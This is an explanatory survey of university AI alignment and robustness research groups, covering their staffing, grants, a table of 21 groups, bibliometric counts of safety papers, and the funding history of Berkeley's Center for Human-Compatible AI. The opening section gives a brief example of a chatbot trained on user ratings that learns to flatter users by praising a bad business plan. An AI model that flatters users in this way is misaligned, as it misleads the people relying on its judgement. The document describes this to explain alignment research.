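# University Research Groups on AI Alignment and Robustness in the 2020s

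## What a university alignment group is, and which ones exist

University research groups on AI alignment and robustness are teams of academics who study how to make machine-learning systems do what people intend, and how to keep them working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A group usually consists of one or more professors and their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Some universities also have a centre, a larger unit with its own staff and budget.

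Alignment and robustness researchers also work at AI companies and safety organisations. AI companies are the firms that train leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they have their own safety teams. Safety organisations are non-profits, separate from universities and companies, founded to reduce risks from advanced AI. Several of the professors in the table below also have a role at a company, and one runs a non-profit.

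### Alignment, robustness and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers have to train the system on something they can measure, which never exactly matches that intention. For example, a chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings learns to praise a bad business plan, because people like to hear that they are right. The training rewards this praise even though nobody wanted the chatbot to mislead users.

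Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or when an adversary has chosen them. A spam filter that blocks "free pills" may let through "fr3e p1lls". The altered text is an adversarial example, an input changed to make a model get it wrong. In photographs, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Unusual conditions can also cause errors without an adversary. For example, a driving system trained only on dry Californian roads may misread a lane under snow.

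Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, an interpretability researcher looks at the numbers inside the model, changes some of them, and checks whether the decision changes too. The bank could also have a language model write a justification, but that text may have little to do with the calculation behind the refusal.

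Alignment and robustness overlap, and researchers disagree about how much. Ben Plaut, a postdoctoral researcher listed in *Our People*, the directory of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. He thinks many safety failures happen because models handle these inputs badly. If he is right, much of alignment is a robustness problem, but not all of it, because a chatbot that flatters its users fails even on ordinary questions.

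This fuzziness affects which groups belong on a list. Arb Research, a consultancy, publishes an annual review of technical AI safety that leaves out security and resilience. But the review has an entry for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. A professor who studies how to break models could therefore be included or left out. The table below includes robustness researchers.

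### Who does the work

The principal investigator is the professor who leads a group, wins its grants and is responsible for its spending. The university provides the building, runs payroll and awards the students' degrees, while the professor raises most of the money to pay the group's members.

Doctoral students run most of the experiments. An American doctorate in computer science takes about five years, and for most of that time the student works on problems close to the supervisor's own, so applicants are better off choosing a supervisor than a university. For that reason, the careers charity 80,000 Hours organized its guide for applicants, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, by professor, with rows for David Bau at Northeastern, Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and Ruth Fong at Princeton, among others.

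Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, have a doctorate and work on contracts of one to a few years. They have more freedom than students but less job security than professors. Khanh Nguyen, another of the Berkeley centre's postdocs, earned his doctorate at Maryland and spent a year at Princeton before coming to work with Stuart Russell, the centre's best-known professor. Karthika Mohan was a postdoc there from 2017 to 2021 and then became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Hers is the traditional route, but it is slow, and each professor trains far more people than will ever become professors.

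### Tenure, leave and the conference calendar

In the United States, a new assistant professor typically has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent appointment that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. Senior colleagues judge the case on papers, grants and letters from outside experts, so an untenured principal investigator has a strong reason to pick problems that will yield a publishable result within a year. After tenure, they can take on slower and riskier problems.

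A professor can also take a leave of absence to work elsewhere, often at an AI company in the case of alignment researchers, while keeping the university post. Sam Bowman of New York University (NYU) began a research leave in summer 2022 and went to lead a research group at Anthropic. He later wrote on his NYU homepage that he still advised research at the university but accepted no new students. At the time, he expected the leave to run through at least 2025. A group that stops accepting students shrinks as its members graduate, unless colleagues step in.

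When a group's leader goes on leave, it can be hard to tell from outside who is in charge. In July 2026 NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the leaders of its Alignment Research Group. Bowman's own biography, the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, says he led the group "during 2022-24" and describes his leave as long-term. His biography is probably the better guide to who runs the weekly meetings, and the university may just be relying on formal titles.

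Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, joined OpenAI in 2023 to lead the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models, and left in May 2026. On 19 October he announced his return in a post that La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduced, writing that his departure had turned out to be "more of a sabbatical". Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that he was still on leave from his professorship at the time.

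Reporters do not always distinguish leave from resignation. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who does not head an alignment group, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and said he would go to OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reported that he was leaving the university, while the *Toronto Star* reported that he was taking a leave. The difference affects whether his department can look for a permanent successor, because a professor on leave still holds the post.

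A group's work also follows the conference calendar. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the largest general ones are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed date, reviewers score it, the authors reply to the criticisms, and the organisers reject most papers. A handful of accepted papers is enough for a doctoral thesis, while a case for tenure takes a long run of them.

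Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, while researchers in AI ethics have had two since 2018. To assemble a body of safety papers, they had to supplement the peer-reviewed work with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because people in the field often release new results as preprints (papers posted before review) or blog posts.

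A university group writes for both tenure committees and researchers at companies and safety organisations. The researchers may read a preprint the week it appears, and a blog post can change what they work on. Tenure committees give little credit for blog posts, and a professor without tenure has to satisfy the committee first, even when the researchers are the ones who could use the result.

### What a centre adds

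The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has a wider range of staff than an ordinary research group. Besides its professors, it lists an executive director, an assistant director, several research scientists and a policy fellow with a doctorate in political science. It also has a research engineer, Ian Baker, who spent more than two decades building commercial software and wants to bring the same engineering practice to academic work on alignment. An ordinary group would rarely have anyone like him, because its code is written by students who leave when they graduate.

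Russell's executive assistant works inside the centre but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit. Such outside bodies can often hire and spend with less paperwork than a public university.

Centres also give affiliations freely, so adding up their faculty lists would overcount alignment researchers. The Berkeley list includes professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, as well as Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley who works mainly on inequality and healthcare. It is also out of date in places. The entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

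CoRe Safe AI, at Carnegie Mellon, is a centre formed around a research question rather than a famous professor. *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* sets out its programme, which is to study dangers that today's systems do not yet show but that researchers should expect from later ones. The centre's founders worry that a field that experiments only on current models will miss these dangers. It is equally reasonable to worry that such work is hard to test, since nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist, and conference reviewers are hard to convince of its value. The centre's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, which was known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy.

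### Grants, gifts and a worked budget

A grant pays for a stated project and requires the professor to report on the work, while a gift largely lets the professor decide how to use the money. Most principal investigators rely on both. The NYU Center for Data Science's page on Sam Bowman lists a National Science Foundation award and a Google award, both from 2021. Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley received an early-career fellowship in 2023 to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

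Indirect costs are the percentage that a university adds to a grant's direct costs to pay for buildings and administration. American universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and publish it. Harvard's rate for on-campus research was 69% in early 2025. The other figures in this one-year budget are invented round numbers for a small group.

| Item | Cost | Does the indirect rate apply? |
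|---|---|---|
| Stipends and benefits, two doctoral students | $100,000 | Yes |
| Tuition, two doctoral students | $60,000 | No |
| Salary and benefits, one postdoc | $90,000 | Yes |
| Summer salary, principal investigator | $20,000 | Yes |
| Rented computing | $25,000 | Yes |
| Conference travel | $15,000 | Yes |
| **Direct costs** | **$310,000** | |
| Indirect costs (69% of $250,000) | $172,500 | |
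| **Total** | **$482,500** | |

Federal rules exclude tuition and expensive equipment from the base that the rate applies to, so here the university charges 69% on $250,000 and not on the full $310,000. In general the total is *D* + *r* × *B*, where *D* is the direct cost, *r* the rate and *B* the part of *D* in the base. In this budget the university keeps about 36% of the total grant ($172,500 out of $482,500), not 69%.

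If a foundation caps overhead at 10% of the same base, the same people and computers cost it $335,000. The total size of two offers is therefore a poor way for a professor to compare them. The university still has to pay for things like heating, and when a funder covers less than the real overhead, the university has to find the difference elsewhere.

Gifts are usually exempt from most of this, but they can be small. In July 2026 Microsoft gave the Alignment Research Group at NYU an unrestricted $25,000 when the group joined the company's External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities that work with Microsoft on AI safety and security. In the invented budget, that would pay for one year of computing, or less than a third of the $80,000 that one doctoral student costs with tuition.

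A gift from Mace AI, a Miami firm that tests other companies' AI agents the way a hacker would, is paying for one doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's Aikyam Lab at the University of Virginia. The student will work on interpretability and safety. The gift covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed. The UVA School of Data Science announced it in October 2026 in *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

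One year of funding covers only a fraction of a doctorate, so unless Mace AI renews, Agarwal has to find the rest of the money himself. The arrangement could also affect his independence, because the firm sells security testing for AI agents and is paying for research into how such agents make decisions. Nothing suggests that it steers the work, but a donor who decides each year whether to renew has some leverage even without asking for anything. This is one reason professors value long grants despite the reporting requirements.

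### The groups, by country

The table lists 21 groups. Each group works on several things, so the questions listed are simplifications. The last column gives the year of the latest evidence that the leader held the post. Leaders marked 2025 may have moved since, and a few probably have, given how much the people above have moved.

| Country | University and group | Leader | Main question | Leader's post |
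|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | UC Berkeley, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell | How can a machine act well while it is unsure what people want? | Professor and director of the centre (2025) |
| United States | UC Berkeley, Steinhardt's group | Jacob Steinhardt | Can AI systems help people understand other AI systems? | Associate professor; also chief executive of Transluce (undated) |
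| United States | UC Berkeley, InterACT Lab | Anca Dragan | How should robots allow for the people around them? | Associate professor; also at Google DeepMind (2025) |
| United States | MIT, Madry's group | Aleksander Madry | Why do tiny changes to an input fool a model? | On leave, at OpenAI (October 2026) |
| United States | Carnegie Mellon, Kolter's group | Zico Kolter | Can anyone prove that a model resists attack? | Professor; also on OpenAI's board (2025) |
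| United States | Carnegie Mellon, Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Vincent Conitzer | How should AI agents behave towards one another? | Professor (2025) |
| United States | NYU, Alignment Research Group | Sam Bowman, He He, Mengye Ren | What are the longer-term risks of deploying very capable language models? | Bowman on leave, at Anthropic; He and Ren assistant professors (July 2026) |
| United States | Northeastern, Bau's group | David Bau | Which computations inside a language model produce its answers? | Faculty (2025) |
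| United States | Stanford, Center for AI Safety | Clark Barrett, Mykel Kochenderfer | Can engineers verify that an autonomous system will behave safely? | Faculty (2025) |
| United States | Princeton, Henderson's group | Peter Henderson | How easily does further training strip out a model's safeguards? | Faculty (2025) |
| United States | Harvard, Wattenberg's group | Martin Wattenberg | How can people see what a model has learned? | Faculty (2025) |
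| United States | Wisconsin–Madison, Li's group | Sharon Li | Can a model notice that an input is unlike its training data? | Faculty (2025) |
| United States | Virginia, Aikyam Lab | Chirag Agarwal | How do AI agents reach their decisions? | Assistant professor (October 2026) |
| Canada | Toronto, Grosse's group | Roger Grosse | Which training examples caused a given behaviour? | Faculty; also at Anthropic (2025) |
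| Canada | Montréal and the Mila institute | David Krueger | How do models come to generalise in unsafe ways? | Faculty (2025) |
| United Kingdom | Oxford, Abate's group | Alessandro Abate | Can mathematics guarantee that a learning system stays within safe limits? | Faculty (2025) |
| Switzerland | ETH Zurich, Tramèr's group | Florian Tramèr | How do attackers mislead AI systems, and what stops them? | Faculty (2025) |
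| Germany | Tübingen, Hein's group | Matthias Hein | How badly can a classifier fail in the worst case? | Faculty (2025) |
| Israel | Technion, Belinkov's group | Yonatan Belinkov | Which parts of a language model carry which information? | Faculty (2025) |
| China | Peking University, alignment team | Yaodong Yang | How can training make a model both helpful and harmless? | Faculty (2025) |
| China | Tsinghua, Huang's group | Minlie Huang | How can testers find unsafe behaviour in chatbots? | Faculty (2025) |

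Five of the 21 rows include a leader with a role at an AI company. Madry's case is the most recent. Arb Research lists Dragan at Google DeepMind, Bowman and Grosse at Anthropic, and Kolter at OpenAI, where he is a board member, not an employee. Steinhardt's second job is at a non-profit. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as an associate professor and chief executive of Transluce, and LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* adds that he runs a research group at Berkeley. Five is probably an undercount, because the rows based on 2025 information would miss a recent move.

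The table is also biased towards groups that publish in English and professors whom the American safety community already knows. It omits Cambridge and Alberta, both strong in machine learning, because it is not clear who leads an alignment group at either. Krueger moved from Cambridge to Montréal, but older lists of alignment groups still direct applicants to his former department.

### Why these cases

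The cases that follow differ in who funds them, how they organise their work and how close they are to AI companies. Berkeley has a centre with its own staff. MIT and Carnegie Mellon did much of the early work on robustness, and prominent professors at both now have ties to OpenAI. NYU's group has carried on while its best-known leader works at Anthropic. Peking University's team works within China's system of funding and publishing. Northeastern runs a shared service that lets outside researchers study the internals of large models that few groups could afford to host themselves. Researchers at ETH Zurich have worked with Google DeepMind on protecting AI agents from attack. The last cases are LawZero, Transluce and FAR.AI, whose founders decided that a university was the wrong place for the work, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

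These groups differ most sharply from one another and are among the most visible in the field. They can show how each arrangement works and what difficulties it runs into, but not how common it is, because a low-profile group with one assistant professor and two students, which may well be typical, leaves much less of a record.

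## How much of the research universities do

Universities publish more AI safety papers than companies do, but researchers cite the papers of a few companies far more often. The universities' share of the field can't be measured precisely, because there is no agreed definition of a safety paper and companies don't publish all their work. Existing counts still give a fair idea of who writes the papers, who collaborates on them and whose papers other researchers use.

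### Safety papers at the main conferences

The most complete count of conference papers, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

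| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The sharpest rise came in 2024, probably because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had given researchers a new kind of system to study.

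Interpretability is the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. It is followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another 164 papers cover scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest that interpretability may suit universities particularly well, because researchers can work on it without the largest models and it produces publishable papers.

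The compilers found only nine papers on control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. They found only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. These low numbers probably reflect publishing habits more than the amount of research, since the count excludes preprints and blog posts.

The compilers also searched the papers for the names of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and tried to work out which organisation had led each paper. MATS, a fellowship programme, led the most by this count, with 48 papers, followed by Mila in Montréal with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every paper that an organisation's people co-wrote puts companies first, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. So company researchers often join projects that someone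 else leads. Mila's figure is slightly inflated because the compilers credited it with some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored, and were stricter with companies.

Most university departments are not on the list of tracked organisations, so a paper by a professor and two students will usually match no entry on it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one, or 16%. The tracked organisations are producing far more papers than before, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

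Most of the other 804 papers probably come from university groups with no tie to the safety community, although some must come from companies missing from the list. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change the overall result. Funding links are also concentrated. Over all the years, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten.

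### The people who connect universities and companies

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by a group of social-science doctoral students with Columbia University addresses, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, chosen by hand. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The study links any two people who wrote a paper together, and the link is weaker if the paper had many authors. Each link has a weight of 1 for a paper with two authors and a third for a paper with ten.

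They then calculated each person's betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla write a paper at a university, and Carla later writes one with Dev and Eli at a company. The other four people form six pairs. Ana and Ben are linked directly, as are Dev and Eli, but the remaining four pairs are connected only through Carla. Her betweenness is therefore 4, and everyone else's is 0.

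If Ana now writes a paper with Dev, Carla's score falls to 2. Ana and Dev are now linked directly, and two other pairs have a second route that is just as short, so Carla gets only half a point for each. In general, the betweenness of a person *v* is the sum of *σ*(*s*,*t*|*v*) / *σ*(*s*,*t*) over all pairs of other people *s* and *t*, where *σ*(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest routes between them and *σ*(*s*,*t*|*v*) is the number of those that go through *v*.

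Fewer than 10% of authors have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between others in a network. Most of them switched sector in mid-career. Sam Bowman, for example, was an established professor at NYU when he moved to Anthropic. A minority published as students and then took company jobs.

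The students ranked institutions by a different measure, eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it works with others that also score highly. Elite universities rank highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers in the sample but rank much lower, because they write more of their papers without outside partners. A paper by a single company's staff creates no link to another institution, however important the paper is. The ranking is therefore good evidence that universities collaborate more, but it can't show that they do more of the research.

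Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, objected that 200 papers is a small sample, since people at MATS alone had contributed to about 185. He also pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. Kidd has an interest in MATS getting the credit, but the conference count suggests he is right that the rule for assigning a host matters. Its compilers treated a fellowship as the host even if only the acknowledgements mentioned it, and MATS ranked first.

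The students accepted that universities might look more central than they are, for example because fellows may list their graduate programme on papers written during a fellowship. They promised to check how often this happens and planned to compare their results with a larger sample. They said they chose papers by hand because they feared that keywords would distort the picture of a fragmented field. Choosing by hand could distort it too, because they checked the sample against four reading lists, including one from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a Harvard syllabus, and academics may more readily remember other academics' papers.

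The finding about people is more robust than the one about institutions because it doesn't depend on universities coming first. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, also argues that researchers with ties to both universities and companies connect the two.

### Company papers and their citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability.

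The study divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the credit for the paper and half its citations. By this method, the universities have 438 safety papers, an average of 73 each, and the companies have 255, an average of 51 each. Google DeepMind still publishes more than any university in the sample.

The share of each side's work that goes to safety is easy to get wrong. Next to those figures, the table in the paper gives 3,140 academic and 1,272 corporate papers for "All Generative AI", which would make the safety shares 14% and 20%. But these larger numbers leave out the safety papers, as a comparison with the totals elsewhere in the paper makes clear. The correct sums are:

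- Universities: 438 / (438 + 3,140) = 438 / 3,578, or about 12%.
- Companies: 255 / (255 + 1,272) = 255 / 1,527, or about 17%.

Universities publish more safety papers than companies because they publish more papers overall, although companies devote a somewhat larger share of their published research to safety.

Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers have 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the universities' papers have 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind alone has more citations than Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Washington and MIT combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities.

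Even after allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper has up to a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, against no more than about 2% for an academic paper. The pattern extends beyond generative AI. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work by Färber and colleagues, who found that AI papers with company authors attracted more citations and online attention than purely academic ones.

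The true gap may be wider still, because the data are missing an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations. On the other hand, Strauss and colleagues took research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but relied on a publication database for the universities, so they can count a company's blog post as research but not a professor's.

Citations are also poor evidence of who had an idea first. Strauss and colleagues note that academics often establish the concepts that companies later refine. A company paper may collect thousands of citations only because many people use the model it describes. The sample is also limited to papers that mention language models, transformers or a few similar terms, so it probably misses much of the robustness research on image classifiers.

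Universities give more attention than companies to some of the risks of products already in use. They produced 53 papers on misinformation and related abuses, such as spam and phishing, while companies produced 8. But only about 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate papers deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish findings that could hurt their products, while outside researchers lack the records of how people use them. University groups can still test chatbots with their own questions.

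### The leading institutions and countries

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers many more institutions. The latest figures in ETO's *AI safety* are for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for every institution with an author on it. A paper by one Carnegie Mellon student and nine Google researchers counts once for Carnegie Mellon and once for Google. The "highly cited" articles are the 10% with the most citations in each year.

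| Institution | Safety articles | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | 53.0 | Outside the top ten |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | Outside the top ten |
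| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 |

Seven of the ten are universities. If only highly cited articles are counted, Tsinghua moves into first place, and Nanyang in Singapore (75) and Washington (73) replace Georgia Tech and Munich in the top ten. About a third of Google's safety articles are highly cited, compared with a quarter of Tsinghua's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

Google is one of a handful of firms, mostly those that train the best-known models, whose papers are very widely cited. Companies in general do not share this advantage. IBM averages 45 citations per article and Amazon 59, both well below Berkeley. Strauss and colleagues' figures for generative AI show a similar pattern, with Microsoft's average of 32 only just above the University of Washington's 30.

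ETO's list of the ten most active companies includes Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93 articles, but omits OpenAI and Anthropic, so it badly understates how much research those two companies do. Both release much of their research on their own websites, and the database that Strauss and colleagues used had no Anthropic papers.

The United States published the most articles, with 11,829, or 21% of the total. China followed with 6,772 (12%), then Germany with 2,588, the United Kingdom with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Among highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%, while India drops to eighth place. China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. The Chinese figures are too low because ETO leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract.

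The American share appears to have halved in a short time. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40% of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% of about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Those shares amount to roughly 12,000 and 13,500 American articles, and the newest figure is lower than either. If American researchers were publishing more every year, a later period should contain more of their articles, so something in the data must have changed as well. More records may now lack the authors' institutions. ETO still includes such articles in the overall total but may be unable to assign them to a country.

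### Safety research and ethics research

Much of the disagreement over totals comes from where the line is drawn between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, because in a trial the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

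This left 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the share of co-authorship links that connect two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They found 83.1% homophily among authors with at least two papers and concluded that the two fields are deeply divided.

Roytburg and Miller's other results make the divide look less severe. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used both safety and ethics terms in their work. In 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the two could reach each other within five steps in the network, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Part of the distance is therefore because ethics researchers are loosely connected to everyone, including one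 another.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the safety and ethics fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how researchers co-author in general, with a few prolific people having many links.

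Even if the divide between safety and ethics research is milder than Roytburg and Miller suggest, estimates of how much universities do depend heavily on whether ethics and bias research is counted. Strauss and colleagues found that companies now pay little attention to ethics and bias in their research, and that academics do most of the work on these topics.

### Why the totals disagree

Counts of safety papers range from 80 to about 56,000. The lowest is from Delaney and colleagues, who looked only at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted only technical papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The highest is the total that ETO's latest percentages imply.

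ETO's definition is "broad by design", according to its *How we define AI safety tools*, and covers almost any research on making AI systems work as intended, without serious side effects, in real conditions. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field had criticised extending the term "AI safety" to subjects such as bias, while others welcomed it.

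A paper on racial bias in a language model that screens job applicants would count as safety research for ETO and for Strauss and colleagues. The conference count has a separate class for ethics and fairness, Roytburg and Miller would put the paper on the ethics side, and Delaney and colleagues would leave it out. Even the two broad definitions differ on a paper about training a model without exposing personal data, because Strauss and colleagues have a category for privacy, while ETO excludes most such research.

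The conference count must also leave out much of the older work on robustness. It includes only 31 safety papers for 2021, when adversarial examples were already a popular subject at all three conferences. Several robustness groups would look almost inactive in those years if judged by this count alone.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly avoided the problem by selecting papers by who wrote them. They added the output of organisations including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. This method finds papers that a keyword search would miss, but it favours organisations that already describe their work as safety, and it can easily miss a professor who doesn't use the word.

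The percentages differ partly because each team uses a different denominator. ETO's second edition defined safety broadly but still put it at about 2% of AI research, because its total included AI articles of every kind from every institution it tracks. Strauss and colleagues' 12% figure for universities is a share of generative AI papers at six leading universities.

The universities' share of the field is larger if the definition includes ethics and bias, since companies publish little on either. But universities probably write most of the conference papers even under a narrower definition, because few of the 2026 papers have links to the companies, safety organisations and funders that the compilers looked for.

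## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, with most of its initial funding from one foundation. Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He thinks the field should stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal and instead build ones that are unsure what people want and therefore let people correct them.

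### How a foundation started a centre

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Russell's partners were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, two professors at Cornell and two at Michigan.

The foundation funded the centre more to build a field than to get any particular result. It expected a centre to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and to let people already working on safety spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. The foundation had been studying how philanthropists create academic fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded new centres. This is fairly weak evidence, since philanthropists whose fields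 never took off may have funded centres too.

Open Philanthropy also backed the centre because of Russell himself. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. At the time he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for a further $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but the decision was months away and competition was strong, so Open Philanthropy did not wait.

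Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good. The grant would cover only a little over half of that $2 million, so the centre would need money from elsewhere to reach it, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give much soon.

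In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant, which totals $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024. The grant averages $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate but only a third of the budget Russell had imagined.

Open Philanthropy remained by far the centre's largest philanthropic funder. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put its contribution at over $17.1 million by June 2022. The next largest donor listed, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given nearly $780,000. The list omits the Leverhulme and DARPA money, but including it would not change the comparison much.

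The five-year renewal ended in 2026. No third grant of the same kind has become public, but the centre is still running, and universities can often spend leftover grant money after the original end date. The foundation's more recent support has been for narrower purposes. For example, Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*, a copy of the grant record, lists a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to Dragan's InterACT Lab.

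### Why a separate charity hired the staff

Some of the centre's support went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that employs Russell's assistant, instead of passing through the university. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy made at least five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI.

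| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time staff and BERI's own core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine-learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of researchers' pay and two years of other support |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A compute cluster and a part-time administrator for it |
| Later; revised May 2025 | $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

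These grants add up to about $3.5 million, a fifth of what the foundation gave the university for the centre directly.

BERI's main advantage is that it has less paperwork. A professor at a public university who wants an illustrator for three weeks may have to wait for an administrator to approve a job description, fit the pay into a fixed scale and then take the contract through the purchasing office. A small charity can pay the illustrator directly. When Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant, it wrote that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI had already done web development and organised events for the centre.

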